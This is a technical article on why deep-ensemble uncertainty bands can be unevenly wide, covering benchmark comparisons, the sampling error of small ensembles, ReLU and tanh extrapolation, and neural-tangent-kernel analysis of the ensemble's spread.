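Deep ensembles scored well despite the fault in their bands, which suggests they weren't simply bad at estimating uncertainty. They came first or joint first by both scores on the absolute value, the step, the kink and the third sine curve, and never came lower than third on any curve. On the step, they won outright, with a likelihood score (where lower is better) of −2.49, compared with −1.04 for NOMU and −0.61 for the Gaussian process. Even on the Levy function, where the fault was clearest, they tied for first on likelihood and came third on area.

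The table compares the median scores over all 5,000 runs with the results of a second experiment, described below. The likelihood scores leave out the constant ½ ln 2π. The last row is a control that uses NOMU's average prediction with the same width at every input.

| Method | Area, ten curves | Likelihood score, ten curves | Likelihood score, random networks, 1 input | 2 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
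| NOMU | 0.21 | −1.76 | −1.65 | −1.16 | −0.37 |
| Gaussian process | 0.33 | −1.74 | −1.08 | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.22 | −1.75 | −0.38 | −0.77 | −0.13 |
| Dropout | 0.30 | −1.02 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| Hyper deep ensemble | 2.04 | 0.59 | 8.47 | 9.11 | 8.41 |
| Constant width | – | – | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.33 |

On the ten curves, the deep ensemble scored almost the same as NOMU. Across nine standard data sets with noisy outputs, it did better than NOMU on four, equally well on two and worse on three, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Heiss and colleagues took the ensemble's scores on these data sets from the original deep ensembles paper. On a record of the sun's brightness with five intervals held out, the ensemble scored −1.28, compared with −1.44 for NOMU and −1.24 for the Gaussian process, though this was a single run.

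These results fit the method's reputation. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. They report that deep ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, although the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. But the standard data sets mostly test predictions among the training data. Heiss and colleagues also used versions of these data sets with a range of inputs removed, which would have revealed more about predictions in gaps, but they didn't include deep ensembles in that comparison.

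The scoring for the ten curves also helped deep ensembles. Each run had its own best calibration factor, so the likelihood score didn't suffer when a band was ten times too narrow in one run and about right in the next. The scores are also medians, which barely change if a minority of runs go badly wrong. A user with one data set doesn't know the best factor in advance and can't rely on having a typical run.

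### Two hundred random networks

The second experiment removed both advantages. Heiss and colleagues generated 200 curves to serve as the truth, each the output of a large network with random Gaussian weights. They drew eight training points per input dimension, chose one calibration factor for each combination of method and input dimension, and averaged the likelihood scores over the 200 curves.

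Because the prior is known in this design, "justified" also has a precise meaning. A band is justified if it matches the posterior under that prior. Nobody can calculate this posterior for a network of this size, but Heiss and colleagues prove that methods can be compared with it anyway. As the number of random curves grows, the average likelihood score approaches the sum of a constant, which is the same for every method, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct posterior at each input to the method's prediction. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero only if they are the same. A method with a better average score is therefore closer to the correct posterior.

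With one input, the deep ensemble's average score of −0.38 was 1.27 worse than NOMU's, so NOMU gave the true values a probability density about 3.6 times as high on average (geometric mean). The deep ensemble's margin of error was also larger, at ±0.36 compared with ±0.10, so its quality varied more from curve to curve.

The constant-width control scored better than the deep ensemble with one and with five inputs, and about the same with two. Part of its advantage could come from using NOMU's average prediction, and with one input the margins of error overlap slightly. Still, if the variation in the deep ensemble's width had been a good guide to where its predictions were wrong, the ensemble should have beaten a band of constant width. Heiss and colleagues used the control for a different purpose, to show that the test stops being informative with ten or more inputs. With that many inputs,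 almost every random test point is far from the data, and a constant width is nearly right.

### Choosing where to measure next

Uneven widths do the most harm when an algorithm acts on them. Bayesian optimization tries to find the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. A common rule is to measure next where the upper edge of the band is highest, since the function could be large there, either because the prediction is high or because the band is wide.

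Suppose the average prediction is 0.2 at both ends of the range, and the half-width is 0.6 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so the upper edges are 0.8 and 0.3. The algorithm measures the left end first and doesn't measure the right end until no other upper edge is above 0.3. If the true function reaches 0.7 on the right, the algorithm may run out of measurements before finding it. No calibration factor can correct the order, because the two predictions are equal.

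Heiss and colleagues gave each method eight random starting points and 64 further measurements on five functions, with 5, 10 and 20 inputs. They started each method with two different average widths and kept whichever worked better. The table shows the average shortfall, the distance between the best value found and the true maximum, as a percentage of that maximum.

| Method | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
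|---|---|---|---|
| NOMU | 2.9% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Gaussian process | 5.0% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Dropout | 4.7% | 7.0% | 13.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 5.2% | 11.5% | 17.1% |
| Hyper deep ensemble | 7.1% | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| Random choice | 19.3% | 23.5% | 28.0% |

With 20 inputs, only random choice had a larger shortfall than the deep ensemble. The ensemble did significantly worse than random choice on the Levy function, but it tied for first on some other functions.

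The shape of the band doesn't explain all of this. Hyper deep ensembles had by far the worst bands in the regression tests, yet they beat ordinary deep ensembles on the problems with 10 and 20 inputs. Dropout, which has a tube-shaped band, had the smallest shortfall of any method with 10 inputs. The result also depends on the average prediction. In addition, Heiss and colleagues enlarged the calibration factor whenever an algorithm was about to measure almost the same place again, which helps methods whose bands don't close at the data. The optimization results show that deep ensembles can be a poor choice for this task, but they are weak evidence about why.

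### Is the extra width really unjustified?

Some of it probably isn't. Heiss and colleagues themselves note that deep ensembles sometimes captured higher uncertainty where the curve bends sharply, for example around a kink. If the training points follow one straight line on the left and another on the right, the curve has to bend somewhere in between, and the data don't show exactly where. A wider band there is useful information. The absolute value, step and kink curves, on which deep ensembles did best, all have one abrupt change and are simple elsewhere. (The networks' own curves consist of straight pieces, so their average predictions may also have suited these functions unusually well.)

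A small experiment tested a deep ensemble on a function of two inputs that was −1 when the first input was negative and 1 otherwise. The second input had no effect. The training data were 16 points on a regular four-by-four grid. The ensemble's uncertainty band was widest near the jump, which reflects the effect of the first input, but its width varied irregularly along the jump. Reversing the second input leaves the training data unchanged, so a prior that treats both directions of that input alike gives a width that is symmetric in it. The location of the jump can justify the extra width around it, but not the irregularities along it.

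This is better evidence for the criticism than the Levy picture. The eight points in that run were at random positions, so one end of the range may have been farther from the data than the other, in which case some difference in width would have been correct. Heiss and colleagues also judged the shapes by eye. They write that the fault occurs "frequently" or "at times" but don't count how often it occurs or measure how arbitrary the shapes are.

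They also had an interest in the outcome, since they judged the other methods by requirements that NOMU's design enforces. They chose settings for NOMU that worked well across all the test curves and changed two of those settings for the random networks, while the other methods kept standard values from the literature. This probably matters less than it seems, because NOMU still beat the other methods in tests with one input when they varied its settings over a wide range, and the ten-curve scores they published were as good for deep ensembles as for NOMU. The bands' failure to close at noise-free training points is also an error under any reasonable prior, regardless of who reports it.

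The way a deep ensemble works also gives little reason to presume that its widths are right. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that the disagreement between members involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so one has to check in each case whether it grows on unfamiliar inputs. The spread comes only from randomness in training, so the band is wide where the trained members happen to predict different values. The location of the data influences those predictions, but nothing in the method makes their spread match the posterior under any particular prior.

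The experiment can't show how much of the unevenness is due to chance. Every run used new training points as well as new starting weights, so the differences between runs reflect both. Training many new ensembles of five on the same eight points could separate the two effects. If the same end of the range were wider every time, the cause would be the data or the design of the networks, but if the wider end kept changing, the cause would be the random starting weights.

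## Uneven widths from few networks and their straight-line extrapolation

A deep ensemble usually calculates its spread at each input from the predictions of only five networks. This estimate is imprecise, so the band can be wider on one side of the data even if nothing about the data or the networks favours that side. If we assume the predictions are normally distributed, we can calculate how uneven the widths are likely to be. The networks' design also affects the widths because it limits how their curves can continue beyond the data.

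### How far off a spread from five members can be

If one network design were trained many times on the same eight points, each time with new random starting weights, its predictions at a given input would follow some distribution. We call the standard deviation σ of that distribution the true spread, meaning only that it is the value an unlimited number of members would give. It need not equal the model uncertainty. A real ensemble has M members, so it provides M predictions from this distribution, and the measured spread s is their standard deviation, calculated with the divisor M − 1.

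If the draws are independent and normally distributed, with measured spread s and true spread σ, then (M − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of M − 1 squared standard normal values. With five members, this quantity lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. Dividing by four and taking the square root shows that the measured spread is then between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one. With twenty members, the limits are about 0.68 and 1.31. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* approximates the relative standard error as 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 35% for five members and 16% for twenty. Halving the error takes about four times as many networks.

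Predictions from real networks need not be normally distributed, but normal theory fits well in at least one case. *Deep Neural Network Driven Simulation Based Inference Method for Pole Position Estimation* (2025) uses networks to estimate two properties of a particle resonance. The study repeatedly divided a large collection of results into groups of size M and compared each group's average with the average of the whole collection. It squared the difference and divided it by the variance of the group average, estimated from the group's own spread. This ratio would average 1 if the true spread were used. When the spread is estimated from the group, normal theory predicts an average of (M − 1)/(M − 3), which is 2.00 for groups of five, 1.29 for ten and 1.02 for a hundred. The measured values were 1.87, 1.27 and 1.03.

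The imprecision also helps explain the very poor likelihood scores of small squared-error ensembles. The score divides by the measured variance, so a spread that is far too small by chance worsens it much more than one that is too large improves it. With the divisor M, the average of σ²/s² is M/(M − 3), which falls from 2.5 for five members to 1.43 for ten, a drop of 43%. On the Boston housing data, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the score of such ensembles improved from 17.28 with five members to 10.61 with ten, a drop of 39%. The margins of error were large, at 6.17 and 4.37, so the close match may be partly luck.

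### One end wider than the other

Suppose that the members' predictions in the running example have the same true spread at the two ends, x = −1 and x = 1, and that the predictions at one end are independent of those at the other. The ratio of the two measured variances then follows an F distribution with four degrees of freedom for each variance.

For five members, the calculation is short. Let u be the left end's share of the sum of the two variances. Under these assumptions, u has the density 6u(1 − u) between 0 and 1. If one end is more than twice as wide as the other, its variance is more than four times as large, so u is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The probability of that is

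2(1 − 3 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.8³) = 0.208.

The wider end of the band is therefore at least 1.44 times as wide as the narrower end in half of all ensembles, more than twice as wide in about 21%, and more than 3.1 times as wide in 5%.

| Members | Measured ÷ true spread, middle 95% | Chance that one end is over twice as wide | Ratio exceeded in 5% of ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.67 | 21% | 3.10 |
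| 10 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 5% | 2.01 |
| 20 | 0.68 to 1.31 | 0.4% | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.86 to 1.14 | under 0.1% | 1.22 |

The least certain assumption is that the members' predictions at the two ends are independent. If members that are high on the left also tend to be high on the right, the two measured spreads tend to be both too large or both too small, and their ratio is less extreme. A correlation of 0.5 between the predictions lowers the 21% to 16%, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 7%. Correlations of −0.5 and −0.8 have the same effect.

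The probabilities also apply only to two places chosen in advance. A reader who remembers the most striking of many plots will see large ratios far more often. Among ten independently trained ensembles of five, there is about a 90% chance that at least one has a band more than twice as wide at one end as at the other. The Levy picture from Heiss and colleagues shows a single run, and chance could easily have produced it.

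### Why chance produces smooth shapes

The same five curves determine the band's width at every input, so random errors in the width are correlated between nearby inputs. If the members' predictions at two inputs are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the measured variances there have a correlation of ρ². At neighbouring inputs, ρ might be 0.95, which gives the variances a correlation of 0.90, so a band that is too wide at one input is usually too wide at the next. For two distant inputs with ρ = 0.3, the correlation is only 0.09, so the band can be too wide in one region and too narrow in another.

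In an extreme case, four of five members predict zero throughout a gap in the data, while the fifth has a bump of height h(x). The sample standard deviation is then h(x)/√5, or about 0.45 times the height of the bump, so the outline of the band is a scaled copy of one network's curve. The data don't require the bump, and another random start would probably put it elsewhere or leave it out, but on the plot it looks like real information about that part of the gap.

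Results from car aerodynamics suggest that members' errors extend over large areas. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* calculated the uncertainty of a car's drag from predicted forces at many points on its surface, first by treating the points as independent and then by calculating the drag separately for each of five ensemble members. The second method gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large. Independent errors largely cancel when they are added over a surface, but a network that predicts too much pressure at one point tends to do so at nearby points too. For dropout, the two methods' results differed by a factor of only about 1.1.

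### Straight lines beyond the data

Many regression networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as their activation function, the function that each unit applies to its input. It returns max(0, z), so negative inputs become zero and positive inputs stay as they are. For one input and one hidden layer, *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) writes the network in a form equivalent to

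f(x) = ax + b + Σⱼ cⱼ max(0, wⱼx + dⱼ).

Each term in the sum is zero on one side of x = −dⱼ/wⱼ and a straight line on the other. The curve therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, with at most one kink per unit. Beyond the outermost kink on either side, no unit switches on or off, so the curve continues as a straight line.

Deeper networks and networks with several inputs behave the same way. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) includes networks with convolutional and residual layers in this class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) uses the fact that the regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. Since there are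 finitely many regions, a ray, which is a straight path that starts at one point and never ends, must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.

This argument doesn't show where the last kink lies. A network could have kinks far beyond the data, so its curve might still be bending at the edge of a plot. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions outside the training range, along directions from the origin, and the fits always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that for a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent under idealized conditions, the slope approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses the difference between what the architecture can represent and what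 training converges to.

The origin matters in this theorem because a ReLU network's behaviour depends on where zero is. Kim (2025) proves in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* that when all the training data lie very far from the origin, a very wide network's curve is quadratic near the origin. Training on calendar years around 2000 without rescaling them, and then predicting for the year 1, is closer to this case than to the one Xu and colleagues studied. Rescaling inputs to a range such as −1 to 1 avoids this case.

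### How a band can close where there are no data

Straight tails give the band a simple formula. Let t be the distance beyond a point after which every member is straight, and write a member's prediction there as a + bt. The intercept a and the slope b differ between members, so the variance of their predictions at t is

Var(a) + 2t Cov(a, b) + t² Var(b).

Far from the data, the last term dominates and the spread grows in proportion to t, unless all the slopes are equal. Closer in, the band can first narrow if the covariance in the middle term is negative. Members with high intercepts then tend to have low slopes, so their lines converge before they separate.

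If three members predict 1 − 0.5t, 0 and −1 + 0.5t, their intercepts have variance 1, their slopes have variance 0.25, and the covariance between the two is −0.5, all with the divisor M − 1. The predictions then have variance 1 − t + 0.25t² = (1 − 0.5t)².

| Distance t | Predictions | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −2, 0, 2 | 2 |

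At t = 2, the three lines cross, so the band has zero width. It looks like a band at a noise-free training point, although there are no data nearby. Multiplying the width by a calibration factor leaves it at zero.

The band closes completely only if the correlation between intercepts and slopes is exactly −1, but partial narrowing is common. If the correlation r is negative, the spread falls to √(1 − r²) times its value at t = 0 before it grows again, which is 60% for r = −0.8. Even if intercepts and slopes are normally distributed and independent, five members will show a negative correlation half the time and a correlation below −0.8 about 5% of the time. Whether the narrowing shows on a plot depends on how soon the lines converge.

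None of this can happen if all members pass exactly through the last training point and are straight from there on. Their lines then all start from the same point, and the band widens steadily beyond it. The band can narrow only if the members disagree where their straight tails begin, either because they bend after the last training point or because they miss it. Heiss and colleagues sometimes saw bands that stayed too wide at training points, which happens when members miss those points.

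The formula also shows that the unevenness doesn't average out with distance. At the same distance t on both sides of the data, the ratio of the left width to the right width approaches the ratio of the spreads of the left-hand and right-hand slopes as t grows. Each spread comes from only five slopes, so the earlier probabilities apply here too. An ensemble with unusually varied slopes on the left will have a wider band there however far the plot extends.

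### Activation functions that level off

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is almost flat for large inputs, reaching 0.964 at 2 and 0.995 at 3. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a tanh network of any fixed depth and width approaches a constant along every direction, while a ReLU network approaches a straight line. Their proof depends only on how the activation function behaves at very large inputs, so it extends to close relatives of ReLU such as Leaky ReLU and Swish.

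They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on four curves, using data from −5 to 5 with a gap from −1 to 1, and repeated the training 21 times. Beyond the data, the ReLU networks headed towards plus or minus infinity and the tanh networks levelled off, whichever curve they had learned. Xu and colleagues similarly found that tanh networks extrapolated well when the true curve was a tanh, but not for the other curves they tried.

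If every member approaches a constant, the spread levels off at the standard deviation of those constants. Similarly, the band of a Gaussian process whose kernel fades with distance returns to its prior width far from the data. However, the user of a Gaussian process chooses that prior width, whereas the final width of a tanh ensemble depends on where training leaves the members. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the spread of an ensemble of 100 tanh networks levelled off or even fell in carbon simulations while the errors grew. Saturated units did not fully explain this behaviour.

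The shared activation function can also make all members wrong in the same direction. Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained eight networks, each with 64 hidden units, to predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them. All learned from the same ten points on a known curve. The members were very accurate within the range of the data, roughly 0.35 to 0.45 nanometres. Outside it they deviated from the true curve together, so their spread gave little indication of the error. At larger distances, tanh networks predicted energies that were too low, and ReLU networks predicted energies that were too high. Kahle and Zipoli suspect that the ReLU networks continued the slope at the last training points.

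They then gave each hidden unit an activation function chosen at random from five. The members' predictions became more varied at large distances, and their spread became a better guide to the error, but at short distances the members still shared a bias towards slopes that were too shallow. This test covers only one curve and one set of training points, but the opposite errors of the tanh and ReLU networks are clear evidence that the activation function determined the tail's shape, without any information about the atoms' energy at those distances.

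### What more members correct

More members reduce the sampling error of both the average and the spread. Averaging M members divides their variance by M, so the average of five has a standard error of 45% of the true spread, compared with 10% for a hundred. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) uses this relation to calculate how many members are needed to keep the average within a chosen tolerance with a given probability. Adding members also shrinks bumps in the spread that come from one unusual network, and it reduces chance differences between the two ends, as the table above shows.

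Published advice on ensemble size often relies on scores averaged over many predictions, so widths that are too large in some places and too small in others can partly cancel. For example, *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports no significant improvement in uncertainty scores beyond 12 members, on tasks that include estimating distances in images. Kahle and Zipoli likewise judged that their estimates had converged with eight members, although the approximation above gives a relative standard error of 27% for the spread at a single input.

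Dropout makes it easy to test how the spread changes with the number of samples, because extra samples need no new training. For one airfoil, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compares the pattern of widths from fewer samples with the pattern from 40. The rank correlation was 0.86 for 5 samples, 0.94 for 10 and 0.98 for 20. The pattern's correlation with the actual errors also rose, from 0.57 with 5 samples to 0.66 with 40.

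We can also estimate how much sampling error contributed to the deep ensemble's poor score on Heiss and colleagues' random curves. Suppose the true spread was exactly proportional to the typical error at each input. If the distributions are normal, measuring that spread with five members would worsen the negative log-likelihood by about 0.21, even with the best calibration factor, and measuring it with twenty would worsen it by about 0.03. On curves with one input, the deep ensemble scored 1.27 worse than NOMU, so this kind of sampling error explains only a modest part of the gap. Its share could be larger if some members were unusual, but differences in the average predictions and in the true spread probably account for much of the rest.

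Adding members can't correct the true spread. If every ReLU member becomes straight, a thousand of them still give a band made from straight lines, and if every tanh member underestimates the energy, so does their average. *Position* (2025) reports that, in a simulated example, a ten-member ensemble captured only the randomness of training and underestimated the full variance. More members would only have given a more precise estimate of the variance due to training. In the limit of very many wide networks, the true spread has a formula, but it is not in general the same as the posterior's.

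### Retraining with new seeds

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and so fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Retraining the ensemble with different seeds, but the same training points, network design and other settings, helps separate chance features of a band from reproducible ones. To compare the results, one can plot the spread alone, with the same vertical scale and calibration factor every time.

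1. Before retraining, write down the features to check, such as "wider at the left end" or "narrow near x = 0.8".
2. Train several new ensembles of the original size, each with seeds that no other ensemble uses.
3. Count how often each feature returns, and compare the sizes of the differences as well as their directions.

If the true spreads at the two ends are equal, each new ensemble is equally likely to be wider at either end. Five new ensembles would all be wider at the same end as the original about 3% of the time. Two would match it 25% of the time, so two repeats are weak evidence of a real difference. Someone who has trained twenty members can divide them into four groups of five without training any more, and then use all twenty for the final band.

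If the same end of the band in the running example is wider each time the ensemble is retrained, the measured outputs must be the cause. The training inputs are symmetric, and standard starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so neither can make one end consistently wider. Reflecting the data, so that the output at 0.65 moves to −0.65 and so on, should therefore move the wider end to the other side. Real inputs are rarely symmetric, so their positions may also explain a consistent difference.

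A feature of the band that reappears after retraining with new seeds may still be wrong. All eight of Kahle and Zipoli's tanh networks underestimated the energy at large distances, and eight new ones would probably do the same. Retraining with a different activation function is a useful additional test, because a tail that changes direction with the activation function has little support from the data. New seeds also don't show how the band would change with a different training sample. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, the ensemble's uncertainty correlated at about 0.95 with a separate estimate of the variation between seeds, so the ensemble's spread and retraining with new seeds measure the same source of randomness.

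## What the band measures when the ensemble is large

With unlimited members, an ensemble's band would show the true spread of trained curves at every input. That spread would still depend on how training turns random starting weights into different curves. For very wide networks, a formula describes this dependence and accounts for several of the strange widths.

### How training at one input changes the others

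Suppose a network predicts f(x), and one training step uses a single point (x′, y′). Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight. If the loss is ½(f(x′) − y′)² and the step size is η, the step changes the weights by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). For a small step, the prediction at x then changes by about

−η Θ(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

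Θ is the neural tangent kernel. With a step size of 0.1, an error of 1 at x′ and a kernel value of 0.5, the prediction at x falls by 0.05. If the kernel value is zero, training at x′ does not change the prediction at x.

In a real network, this kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in the infinite-width limit, given a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training. It then depends only on the network's design, including the activation function, the number of layers, and the variances of the starting weights and biases.

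### What remains of the starting function

Let f₀ be the function that a network computes before training, X the training inputs and y the measured outputs. Suppose training continues in tiny steps until every training error is zero. Let e be the vector of errors at the training points, summed over all steps and multiplied by the step size. Training changes the predictions at the training points by −Θ(X, X)e, and this change must equal y − f₀(X), so e = Θ(X, X)⁻¹(f₀(X) − y). The prediction at any other input x changes by −Θ(x, X)e.

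Adding this change to f₀(x) gives the trained network. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the result into two parts:

f(x) = q(x)y + [f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X)], where q(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

The list q(x) has one number for each training point. The fitted mean, q(x)y, is the same for every member, so all the disagreement between members comes from the bracketed term, which is the part of the random starting function that training did not remove. This term is zero at the training points.

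Before training, the outputs of very wide networks follow a Gaussian process with mean zero and some kernel k. The covariance of the trained predictions at x and x′ is therefore

Σ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + q(x)k(X, X)q(x′)ᵀ − q(x)k(X, x′) − q(x′)k(X, x).

Setting x′ = x gives the square of the true spread. The term k(x, x′) is the covariance of the untrained functions, and the term with two q's is the covariance of the corrections that training subtracts from them. The two negative terms measure how closely the untrained function at one input matches the correction at the other. A closer match makes the band narrower.

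### Why the result is not a posterior

If k were the kernel of a prior, Bayes' rule would also subtract a correction from f₀(x), but it would use the list k(x, X)k(X, X)⁻¹ where training uses q(x). The Bayesian list gives the best linear prediction of f₀(x) from the starting values at the training points, so it leaves the smallest possible variance. The two lists agree everywhere if Θ is a multiple of k, but it generally isn't. He and colleagues explain that Θ equals k plus a contribution from all the weights before the final layer.

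Training only the final layer removes the earlier layers' contribution and makes the ensemble's spread match that of an exact posterior, but the earlier layers keep their random initial weights. A method from He et al. trains every layer and adds an untrained random function to each member, so that the spread again matches that of a posterior.

The effect of the mismatch can be calculated for a small example, a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases (the constants that a network adds to its units' inputs), trained on one noise-free point. Let θ be the angle, seen from the origin, between the training point and another input at the same distance from the origin. The starting outputs at these two points have correlation (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/π, while q is (sin θ + 2(π − θ)cos θ)/(2π). At the other input, the ensemble's variance exceeds the posterior variance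 by a fraction sin²θ/(4π²) of the variance before training.

| Angle from the training point | Ensemble variance ÷ starting variance | Posterior variance ÷ starting variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.648 | 0.629 |
| 90° | 0.924 | 0.899 |
| 120° | 1.007 | 0.988 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 |

At 120°, the members disagree slightly more after learning the point than before. This can't happen under Bayes' rule with a fixed Gaussian prior, because a new measurement never increases the posterior variance. But the excess never exceeds 2.5% of the starting variance, so the mismatch between the kernels hardly changes the band in this example. The mismatch could matter more with more layers or training points.

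### Measured outputs and starting weights

In this limit, the measured outputs don't affect the band's width because they don't appear in the covariance formula. The same is true of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. In the running example, the training inputs are symmetric about zero, so the true spread must be the same at x = −1 and x = 1 whatever the outputs are. The formula also can't explain the extra width that Heiss and colleagues sometimes saw around a kink, so that width must come from chance or from something the limit leaves out, such as the finite size of real networks.

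The starting weights, however, affect the width directly. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every starting weight multiplies the starting function by 4 if there is one hidden layer, and by 16 if there are three. It also multiplies all values of Θ by a common factor, but this cancels in q(x), so the average prediction stays the same. With three hidden layers, the band therefore becomes 16 times as wide around the same average. Subtracting each member's starting function before training makes f₀ zero everywhere. The infinitely wide ensemble then has a band of zero width at every input, including the centre of the gap, although it has learned from the same eight points.

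Doubling the weights widens the band by the same factor everywhere, so a calibration factor can compensate for it. But the band's shape depends on where the inputs lie relative to zero.

### Distance from the origin

Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the input to every unit, and so doubles the output. More generally, f(cx) = cf(x) for any positive c. Both kernels have the same property in each of their inputs, so q(cx) = cq(x), and every term in the squared spread at cx is c² times its value at x. Along any ray from the origin, the half-width is therefore exactly proportional to the distance from the origin, even if the ray passes close to the training data.

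A noise-free training point reduces the band's width to zero along the ray from the origin through that point. With two inputs, for example, a training point at (1, 0) also removes all disagreement among the ensemble members at (1000, 0).

We can check this by hand with one input, one hidden layer and one noise-free training point at x = 1 with output y. For positive x, f(x) = xf(1), so every member that fits the point predicts xy at every positive input. For negative x, only hidden units with negative input weights are active. These units output zero at x = 1, where their derivatives are also zero, so training doesn't change them. All members agree for every x > 0, and they keep their initial disagreement for x < 0. (A unit's input weight could change sign during training, but this effect disappears as the network becomes wider.)

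The formula gives the same answer. For positive x, q(x) = x, and the squared spread is x²k(1, 1) + x²k(1, 1) − 2x²k(1, 1) = 0. For negative x, q(x) = 0, and the squared spread is x²k(1, 1). If the starting weights have variance 1 and the output layer divides its sum by the square root of the width, then k(1, 1) = ½, so the spread for negative x is about 0.71|x|. The spread is therefore about 7.1 at x = −10 and zero at x = 1000.

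In this case Θ is exactly twice k, so the band is a correct posterior. The prior contains only curves made of two straight lines that meet at the origin, and one measurement fixes the whole line on its side of the origin. The band looks absurd because hardly anyone would choose that prior, so showing that an ensemble follows Bayes' rule wouldn't be enough to justify the widths of its band.

### What biases change

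A bias in the hidden layer works like an extra input that always equals 1, so the input x becomes the point (x, 1). The network treats two inputs as similar if the angle between their points, measured at the origin, is small. The inputs 0 and 1 are 45° apart, but 10 and 11 are only about half a degree apart.

The table applies the covariance formula to a network with one hidden layer and one input, trained on a single noise-free point. The starting biases also have variance 1.

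| Distance from the training point | Spread without biases, point at x = 1 | Spread with biases, point at x = 1 | Spread with biases, point at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to the left | 0 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 1 to the right | 0 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 2 to the left | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 to the right | 0 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 10 to the left | 6.36 | 6.44 | 0.67 |
| 10 to the right | 0 | 4.73 | 0.71 |

Adding biases makes the band widen by almost the same amount on both sides near the training point. But with the point at x = 1, the band is still 36% wider on the left at a distance of 10. Moving the point to x = 10 also makes the whole band much narrower, about a seventh as wide at a distance of 1. Measuring time from a different year or temperature from a different zero would also change the band, although neither changes what we know about the curve. Kim traces this kind of dependence to the tangent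 kernel of ReLU networks, which changes when the inputs shift but not when they rotate about the origin. Centring the inputs before training therefore affects the uncertainty estimate as well as how easily the network trains.

### What a normalisation layer changes

A normalisation layer rescales the values in one layer of a network so that, for each input, they have mean zero and standard deviation one. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for an infinitely wide ReLU network without such a layer, there is always some training set for which the average prediction grows without limit. If an infinitely wide network has at least one normalisation layer anywhere in it, Θ(x, x) stays below a fixed constant however far away the input is, and the average prediction stays bounded for any training set.

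Their theorems concern the kernel and the average prediction, but they also imply a similar limit on the band. Since k is one part of Θ, the starting variance k(x, x) also stays below the constant. The values in Θ(x, X) can't exceed it either, so the entries of q(x) stay bounded as x moves away from the data. Every term in the squared spread is therefore bounded, so the band can't widen indefinitely.

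In tests on one-dimensional curves, Ziomek and colleagues found that the predictions of networks with a normalisation layer levelled off soon after the data ended, while those of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line. Levelling off can make predictions more accurate. When the researchers trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones, the networks with normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in the target, compared with 31% for the ordinary network.

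They also warn that a stable prediction need not be correct, for instance when a linear trend continues. An ensemble's error would then keep growing while the width of its band stayed roughly constant, as can happen with tanh networks. Normalisation prevents the band from growing without limit, but it doesn't show how wide the band should be.

### Networks of finite width

Real networks have layers of finite width, so their tangent kernels differ from one random start to another, which adds to the ensemble's spread. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) shows that the variance is, to a first approximation, the sum of four parts.

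| Part of the variance | Source of the disagreement | Depends on the measured outputs? | Effect of doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting function | What remains of f₀, using the average kernel | No | Moves closer to the infinite-width value |
| Kernel | Members use different kernels to fit the same outputs | Yes | Halves |
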